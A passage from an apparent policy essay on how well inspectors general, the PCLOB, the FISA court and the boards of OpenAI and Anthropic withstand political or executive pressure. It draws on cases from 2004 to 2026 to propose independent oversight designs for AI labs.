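4. If the inspector does not find the complaint credible, the employee may contact the committees directly. But the employee must first notify the director, then get and follow the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

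A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. The fourth step has no deadline, so a director can keep an employee waiting indefinitely by never issuing the instructions. The director can also miss the deadline in the third step. The employee cannot challenge either failure in court, because the statute rules out judicial review. In the meantime, the employee may tell committee members that they have filed a complaint and when.

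Contractors' employees can use the procedure too, so someone at an AI lab that works for an intelligence agency could already report an abuse in that work. But the definition covers only the federal government's intelligence activities, so it probably wouldn't include an executive's misuse of the lab's own model for private ends.

### The CIA review of 2004

The best evidence for inspectors general comes from the CIA's interrogation programme. John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, finished a review of it on 7 May 2004, while the programme was still running. The full Senate committee got its first briefing more than two years after that review and started its own study almost five years after it.

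The *Special Review* (2004) by Helgerson's office described apparently unauthorised mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and excessive waterboarding. It also described a detainee's death after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. The office concluded that it was hard to measure whether particular techniques produced information the CIA could not have got otherwise.

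Helgerson also resisted pressure over the text. Jack Goldsmith ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding. In *Letter from Jack Goldsmith, OLC, to John Helgerson, CIA Inspector General*, Goldsmith (2004) asked for time to check how the review described his office's advice before Congress saw the review. Helgerson (2004) replied in July that recalling the review to add the department's comments would not be feasible, but he offered to attach them to future copies.

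An inspector general can only report and recommend, so the review did not end the programme, but it made Helgerson unpopular. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported in October that Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, had ordered an internal investigation of Helgerson and his office. Officials said Hayden wanted to know whether the office had treated the detention and interrogation programmes fairly.

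An inspector can be unfair, so somebody should be able to check, but giving that job to the head of the agency under inspection is risky. Hayden's inquiry ended in early 2008, when Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his investigations. Hayden could pressure Helgerson but could not dismiss him, and Helgerson stayed until he retired in 2009.

### The Ukraine complaint

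On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election, partly by pressing its president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August.

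Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to Congress. Instead he consulted the White House and the Justice Department. On 3 September the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president's alleged conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and that Maguire therefore didn't have to forward it.

Atkinson disagreed but did not send the complaint himself. On 9 September he told the House intelligence committee that it existed, without describing its contents. Adam Schiff, the committee's Democratic chair, issued a subpoena four days later and made the dispute public. On 25 September the White House released its record of Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the complaint became public the next day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

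So Congress learned of the complaint because Atkinson used the little reporting power he had left, and because the opposition party controlled the House. Devin Nunes, a Trump ally, had chaired the committee until that January. If he had still been chairman, the committee might not have acted on Atkinson's letter.

On 3 April 2020 Trump notified the committees that he was removing Atkinson, saying he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The law at the time, reproduced in a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) hearing record, required him to give 30 days' notice and "the reasons" for the removal. Trump gave the notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not use the 30 days to finish his work.

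Congress changed the law in 2022 to close most of these gaps.

| What happened to Atkinson | The rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyers overruled him on whether the complaint was urgent | Within the executive branch, only the inspector decides |
| The lawyers said the conduct fell outside the director's authority | The definition covers any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security |
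| Trump gave a general loss of confidence as his reason | The president must give "detailed and case-specific reasons" |
| Trump put him on leave during the notice period | The president can do this only after deciding that the inspector's presence poses a threat |

In 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, accused Atkinson of helping to "manufacture a conspiracy". According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, he relied on second-hand information from the whistleblower and two biased witnesses. The whistleblower hadn't heard the call. But Atkinson only had to decide, within two weeks, whether the complaint appeared credible, and the White House's own record of the call later supported the complaint's central claim. Future inspectors may notice that a director was still attacking one of them over a decision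 more than six years old.

### Seventeen dismissals in one day

The stronger rules soon failed. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress got no advance notice. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings.

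Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them (Law & Crime). She reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not an irreparable injury, and that if they were reinstated, Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. She called the president's authority to remove inspectors general "undisputed" (Government Executive, 2025).

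Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on whether Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) reversed a lower court's judgment that had favoured Slaughter. The decision lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). After this ruling, a law that let presidents dismiss inspectors only for good cause would probably be hard to defend in court too.

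By late July 2026 the court had reinstated nobody and awarded no back pay, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. By the time of Reyes's ruling, Trump had nominated new inspectors general at five of the agencies and the Senate had confirmed one, according to CBS News.

An administration can also weaken inspectors without dismissing them. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that the Trump administration put a hold on funding for the council that supports inspectors general across the government.

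A separate statute gives the inspector general of the intelligence community the same 30-day protection. By Reyes's reasoning, a president who ignored it might face a lawsuit but would still succeed in removing the inspector general.

### A complaint about the director

On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons. According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the report concerned a call in which two foreigners discussed a person close to Trump. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details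 only to her. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first decided that the complaint would be urgent if true, but she could not tell whether it was true. The whistleblower then chose to go to Congress directly, which required instructions from the office of the director named in the complaint. In a second memo on 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The whistleblower still wanted to send the complaint to Congress.

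Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month from June. In September the director's lawyers blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, became inspector general in October and raised the matter with her in December. She said nobody had told her the instructions were outstanding. White House lawyers also looked into whether the president could withhold the material under executive privilege.

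Fox took the complaint to the Gang of Eight on 2 February 2026, at about the time the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. That was 257 days after the employee filed it, compared with the 21 days the law allows for a credible complaint. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* lists a government shutdown among the causes. But the shutdown began in October and lasted 43 days, so it cannot explain the delay over the summer.

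Even then, Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, said his copy was too heavily redacted for him to judge whether the complaint was credible. AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reports that when Bakaj offered to brief members, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material. On 24 February Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote that the whistleblower was still waiting for instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026)).

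The complaint may have been weak. Fox said he would probably not have called it urgent, and Rick Crawford, the House committee's Republican chair, agreed. Fox's past job makes his opinion less persuasive, but Johnson also had doubts, and she was a career official who had served under Joe Biden. The delay is a serious problem either way. Because inspectors can be wrong, the law lets employees take a complaint to Congress even when the inspector doubts it, and Gabbard's office delayed this one for more than seven months.

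### What an inspector can see, and who can remove one

An inspector can learn of a programme that a committee has never heard of from the agency's files or from staff who would never call a senator. That is how Helgerson's office documented individual interrogations while most of the Senate committee knew nothing about the programme. The Justice Department's inspector general later found errors in surveillance applications that judges had already approved.

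Intelligence committees and inspectors general are also vulnerable to different factions. A Speaker can remove members of the House intelligence committee, whereas only the president can remove the inspector general of the intelligence community. Inspectors are therefore most useful against wrongdoing that an agency is hiding from both the White House and Congress. They are much weaker when the president's circle is involved, and one president can replace many of them at once, as Trump did in January 2025. In the earlier example of four overseers, such a mass replacement would be a shared cause of capture.

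### An inspector general for an AI lab

An AI lab's equivalent of the agency's files would be its logs of who used each internal model, with what instructions and permissions. The inspector would need to read these logs directly, including the chief executive's, and to question any employee or contractor. A label such as "trade secret" should not be enough to refuse access. The CIA searched the Senate staff's files, so a lab's executives should also be unable to delete the logs or see which ones the inspector opens. The inspector could compare the logs with the lab's total use of computing power, since a model kept out of the logs would still use chips.

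The second reporting line should bypass the chief executive. A lab's inspector could send reports about senior executives only to an outside body, and send all other reports to the company and that body at the same time. The Gabbard dispute suggests that the lab should also agree in advance how staff can send secret material securely, because an employee may otherwise need help from the person they are accusing.

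A lab's chief executive should not be able to dismiss or suspend the inspector, cut the office's budget, or switch off its accounts, which a lab could do in minutes. If the lab's board can dismiss the inspector, an outside body should have to agree first, because many chief executives have a lot of influence over their boards. A dismissal that breaks the rules should have no effect, so that the inspector keeps working during any legal dispute. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed lack this protection, since the labs can stop using them.

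The intelligence statute requires the inspector general to certify twice a year whether the office has had full and direct access to the information it needs. A lab could also adopt this rule, but require its inspector to certify access every month. The outside body would then know from a missing or negative certificate that something was wrong, even if the inspector could not yet explain what.

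## Do independent boards survive a change of power?

An oversight board can lose most of its members soon after a change of power. Trump removed three of the four sitting members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) within days of returning to office in 2025. A board ought to be harder to capture than a single inspector general, whom a president can dismiss by email, because it has several members, often from different parties and with terms that outlast a president's. OpenAI's board also failed to enforce its decision in 2023, when it dismissed the company's chief executive and he returned five days later.

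The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a public body that reviews government agencies, whereas OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust get their powers from company documents.

| | PCLOB | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The president, with Senate consent | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The existing trustees |
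| Who can remove them? | The president, unless the courts decide otherwise | The nonprofit's board | The trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |
| What does it see? | Agency records, including classified ones | The company's safety work and its assessments of new models | Mostly what the company shares |
| What can it compel? | Agencies must give it access; it has no subpoena of its own | Extra safeguards, or a halt to a release | Nothing directly, but it can replace most of the company's directors |

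### Five seats and no veto

The PCLOB has a full-time chair and four part-time members, all serving staggered six-year terms. At most three may belong to the same party, and the president must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before filling its seats. The board can read any relevant record held by an executive agency and interview the agency's staff, but it cannot stop a programme. To get records from a private company, it must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena.

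The board was weak from the start. When it was still part of the White House, one member, Lanny Davis, resigned because the president's staff had made more than 200 changes to its first report. Congress responded in 2007 by making the board independent and deleting a line under which members served "at the pleasure of the President". But the new board had no members until August 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate them and the Senate was slow to act. Its first full-time chair took office in May 2013, a month before Edward Snowden's first leaks appeared.

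### Two reports from 2014

The leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Officials said the programme had helped to stop terrorists. The PCLOB examined the classified details of the cases they cited and reported in January 2014 that it had found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. By three votes to two, it concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two Republican members disagreed with the legal conclusion, but all five members supported ten of the twelve recommendations.

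President Obama had already heard the board's views in private, and announced some limits on the programme six days before the report came out. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. Congress banned bulk collection the next month, and the NSA stopped it in November. The board helped to discredit the programme, but a leak started the debate, and bulk collection ended only after the court and Congress acted.

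The second report, in July 2014, was much friendlier to the government. It covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. This collection also picks up messages that Americans send to those foreigners. All five members found the core of the programme lawful and valuable but thought some parts came close to being unconstitutional. They recommended tighter rules, and the agencies adopted most of them at least in part. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018.

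The members had seen secret files in both cases and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that they were judging the evidence rather than attacking or defending the agencies. But the board has had less success when it wanted to restrict a programme that Congress likes. In 2023 three Democratic members outvoted two Republicans to recommend that the FBI get court approval before reading the results of searches for Americans in Section 702 data. A similar proposal failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

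### How the board lost its quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed two of the board's three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and soon received dismissal notices, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump also dismissed the third Democrat, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer issue reports as a board.

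LeBlanc and Felten sued. On 21 May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour and ordered officials to stop treating them as removed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). On 1 July, three appeal judges suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, D.C. Circuit, 2025). They noted that the board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for officials who decide cases, but the PCLOB only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten also argued that their removal left the board unable to do its job. The judges replied that similar arguments about other agencies had not persuaded the Supreme Court.

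Like the inspectors general's claim for back pay, the appeal then waited for the Supreme Court's ruling on Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and it was argued in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer relied on the changes of 2007, when Congress moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause from its statute. Those changes are decent evidence of what Congress wanted, but deleting a clause does not supply the explicit language that the judges who suspended Walton's order had asked for.

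Meanwhile the PCLOB kept publishing, and in April 2026, as Congress was about to vote on renewing Section 702, it released a staff report that supported the surveillance. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), whose author favours renewal, FBI searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5% of them complied with the rules. The PCLOB's staff were concerned that agents had become too reluctant to search.

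The American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the board's report on Section 702 was the work of one member who put supporting the administration first (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report's figures may well be right, and a real improvement would justify a more favorable report than the one in 2023, but no other members were left to disagree. A board that has lost most of its members may be worse than one that has been closed, because the government can still cite its reports as independent.

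### *Trump v. Slaughter* and a federal AI board

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could bar presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for causes such as neglect of duty. Many other federal boards came to rely on that precedent. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not suit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal six to three and overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so a president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the decision lets presidents defy the laws they are supposed to carry out.

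Party limits offer little protection now. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) concludes that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan FTC. A limit stops the president's party from filling every seat, but the president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. By 10 July Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, according to Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

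The court left room for a few exceptions. On the same day, it protected the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's unusual history, which no new AI board could claim. It also accepted that an agency with "no part of the executive power" might be treated differently, but it did not fully define that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that, in the court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. AI labs are private parties, so a board that oversees them is in a weaker position than one that only reviews government agencies.

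| What a federal AI board could do | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Write binding rules for labs, sue them or stop a model | Almost certainly not |
| Force labs to hand over records, and report on them | Doubtful, because it would be using public power against private companies |
| Review how federal agencies use AI, and give advice | Possibly, if the statute clearly said so |
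| Investigate labs on behalf of Congress, as part of the legislative branch | Probably, but it could not enforce the law |

The last option rests on *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that allowed people appointed by Congress to gather information but not to enforce the law. The president could not dismiss the members of such a board, though a hostile majority in Congress could still abolish it or cut its budget. For any one board, Congress therefore has to choose between giving it blocking power and protecting its members from dismissal by the president, but it could create one board of each kind.

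Congress can also change how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party's members. These rules would stop a president's remaining appointees from using a regulator's powers by themselves. But a quorum is dangerous for a watchdog, because a president can silence the board by dismissing enough members. An AI watchdog would be safer if any member could publish findings alone, in their own name rather than the board's.

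A different approach is to protect an official below the board. Michael Abramowitz runs Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, and the law requires an advisory board to approve his removal. Trump had dismissed six of that board's seven members, so when officials tried to remove Abramowitz in 2025, no working board could approve it. On 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order keeping him in his job, according to *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The judges reasoned that the president still has ultimate control because he can remove the board's members, who have the power to remove Abramowitz.

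An AI board could have a chief investigator with the same protection. To get the investigator dismissed, a president would first need to fill the board, which takes time and Senate votes. But the Supreme Court left open in *Slaughter* whether presidents can dismiss lower-ranking officials directly, so it could still remove this protection.

### Five days at OpenAI

A company's board does not depend on the president, and OpenAI's looked very strong in 2023. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. No investor could dismiss the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive.

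On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

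None of the people who defeated the board had a legal right to remove it. They won because the company was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Others may have trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves.

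A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman rejoined the board that month. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the directors could not rely on the chief executive to tell them what the company was releasing, even though they had the power to dismiss him.

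### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's other rules would allow the release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and can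 observe meetings of the business's board, but he is not a member.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Their involvement may be the arrangement's best feature, because voters in each state elect the attorney general, and neither OpenAI nor the president can dismiss either official. The separation inside OpenAI is less convincing, because at the time of the restructuring nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to control.

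The committee's clearest power, to halt releases, also comes late in a model's development. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its work was confidential. A committee like this could satisfy the White House Accord's call for independent board committees without telling the public anything.

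### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five people with no financial stake in the company who hold a special class of stock that lets them select and remove some of its directors. The share of directors they select was to grow over time to a majority. Stockholders choose the other directors, and the trustees elect their own successors.

The Trust chose its first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when it later added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. On paper, the trustees can therefore decide who controls the company. They have not publicly removed a director, and no public dispute has shown whether their appointees would overrule Anthropic's executives.

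Stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the design turned out badly, which is reasonable for an untested arrangement. But it lets the people with the most money at stake vote on whether to keep a check on themselves. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the required percentages, and critics pointed out that outsiders could not tell how easily a few large investors might override the trustees.

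The trustees may also struggle to judge what they are told. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined them. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, had joined earlier. Both know government well, but neither is an AI researcher. The Trust is entitled to advance notice of some major company decisions, which is much less than an inspector's right to read an internal model's logs.

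If the Trust's directors dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. The directors would have a better chance of withstanding that pressure if they had written evidence of what had gone wrong and could show it to employees and to someone outside the company.

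## What do judges add when the hearings are secret?

The FISA court consists entirely of federal judges with lifetime appointments. A president can dismiss an inspector general, but only Congress can remove these judges, by impeachment. The court can also refuse a surveillance request, whereas most other intelligence overseers can only report. Its main weakness is that it usually hears only from the government.

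### How the court works

The Chief Justice picks the FISA court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts, and nobody has to confirm his choices. Each serves for up to seven years and cannot serve a second term. Letting one person choose every judge is risky, and critics noted in 2013 that Republican presidents had appointed ten of the 11 to the federal courts. Chief Justice John Roberts has since chosen several judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

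The court gives two very different kinds of approval:

- **Individual orders.** The government must show probable cause to believe that a particular person is working for a foreign power. An order to wiretap an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again.
- **Yearly approval of a programme.** Under Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, the government submits its rules for choosing targets and for searching what it collects. The judge checks the rules against the law and the Constitution, but does not approve the targets.

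Section 702 surveillance has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Individual orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people in 2025. So for each person whose case a judge examines, the agencies choose at least 350 targets on their own.

If the court refuses a request, the government can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review, also chosen by the Chief Justice, and then to the Supreme Court. The target normally doesn't know about the case and cannot appeal. The Court of Review heard its first case in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it.

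In 2015 Congress added outside advisers, called amici curiae, with security clearances and expertise in subjects such as privacy or technology. The court must appoint one when a request raises a new or important legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Since 2024 it must normally appoint one for the yearly Section 702 review too. Advisers do not represent the target and cannot appeal on their own. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the courts must publish how often they appoint advisers and how often they decline to, so outsiders could notice if judges stopped using them.

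The bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows why Congress wanted the FISA court to hear from someone besides the government. The court's judges approved the program more than 30 times from 2006, but none wrote a full opinion on whether it was legal until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. An appeals court that heard both sides ruled it unlawful in 2015.

### Why the approval rate misleads

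The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of figures on the FISA court for 2025. Only one supports the common criticism that the court is a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything.

| What they count | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | All approved, eight of them with changes |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 granted, 82 modified, 15 denied in part, 3 denied in full |

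The approval rate is 100% by the first count, but the court granted only 61% of proposals unchanged by the second. The government must normally send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. If the court raises a problem, the government can amend the request or withdraw it. The first count leaves out most of these amendments and withdrawals.

The second count doesn't distinguish trivial changes from important ones, and it leaves out weak requests that officials never sent because they expected a refusal. Neither count can show whether what the government told the judge was true.

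### Seventeen errors about Carter Page

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four successive orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A different judge approved each one. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

The FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source" for the CIA. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The FBI also kept using reports from Christopher Steele, a former British spy, after Steele's main source had contradicted parts of them. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to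 open the investigation, but he found its explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders were invalid.

The four independent judges all relied on the FBI, so they did not provide four independent checks. Horowitz's office found the errors by reading the FBI's own files and interviewing its staff. It then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, though the Justice Department considered only a few of these problems material.

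Once the judges knew about the errors, they could pressure the FBI, because it needed their approval for future wiretaps. The court ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate, and barred staff facing discipline over the Page case from working on new applications.

### The Section 702 rulings

The court has often found serious problems in Section 702 surveillance and then let it continue with new rules. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He complained that the government had, for the third time in under three years, admitted to substantially misdescribing a major programme. He ruled part of the collection unconstitutional and approved it the next month after the NSA changed its procedures.

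In 2018 Judge James Boasberg, after hearing from advisers, rejected the FBI's rules for searching the data. The government appealed and lost, so the FBI had to keep better records of its searches for Americans. An April 2022 opinion, published a year later, described improper FBI searches for people connected to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, racial justice protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The judges mostly learned of such abuses from Justice Department staff, who audited the searches and reported violations to the court.

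The latest ruling concerns searches that may have escaped those audits. On 17 March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts narrow their results to one American's messages without the written justification the law requires. The court still approved another year of collection, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article based on press accounts of the ruling, argues that nobody logged these searches, so they appear in neither the audits nor the yearly totals.

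If that is right, the official statistics are less reassuring than they look. Newsday reported that searches for Americans fell by about 90% in 2024, to 5,518, which the government credited largely to tighter rules. Some of the drop could instead come from analysts using the filters. The PCLOB's compliance figure would not cover unlogged searches either.

Outsiders cannot check this without the ruling. The law required the administration to declassify the ruling or publish a summary by 13 September, but it had done neither by 27 October. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, accused the administration of illegally hiding the ruling while asking Congress to renew the programme. Even a judge with life tenure can depend on the executive branch to tell the public what the court found.

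### When Yahoo said no

In 2007 Congress passed a temporary forerunner of Section 702. Yahoo refused to hand over messages under the law, arguing that the demands violated its customers' constitutional rights. The government asked the FISA court to force the company to comply.

Yahoo's lawyers could argue against the government, but they could not see all of its evidence. Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. The government then sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled more than $1 billion by the end of the tenth week. Yahoo complied in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeal court published a censored version of its decision in 2009 that did not name Yahoo, and the public did not learn the company's identity until 2013.

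The case shows that a company can argue on behalf of people who don't know the government is watching them. But few companies would risk such fines for their customers' privacy. An AI lab would have even less reason to go to court if its executives wanted to help the officials asking to use its model.

### Congress lets the law lapse

Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 17 April the House rejected a five-year version with some changes, and that 20 Republicans then helped to block the 18-month one. Congress extended the law until 30 April instead.

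On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. It would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. It did not require a warrant for the searches, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). House leaders had also added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate opposed. The next day Congress passed another short extension, for 45 days, with no reforms. The advisers' role therefore stayed the same. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists no change to that role among the House bill's provisions.

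The House rejected a further extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. The surveillance continued because the court's March approval remains valid until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he worried that companies might stop complying. An expiry date gives Congress less control than it appears to, since the agencies can get a new year-long court order shortly before the law runs out.

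### Two courts rule on Anthropic

In 2026 two ordinary federal courts ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic, an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The department based the label on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

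Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law also required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent them six identical notices with no such explanation. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

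Lin had evidence from both sides, and it made a difference. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. He dropped the claim in his next statement, a week later, and nobody now disputes that Anthropic cannot reach the model once it is inside a national security system. In the Page case, by contrast, mistakes went uncorrected through four applications because nobody in court had a reason to look for them.

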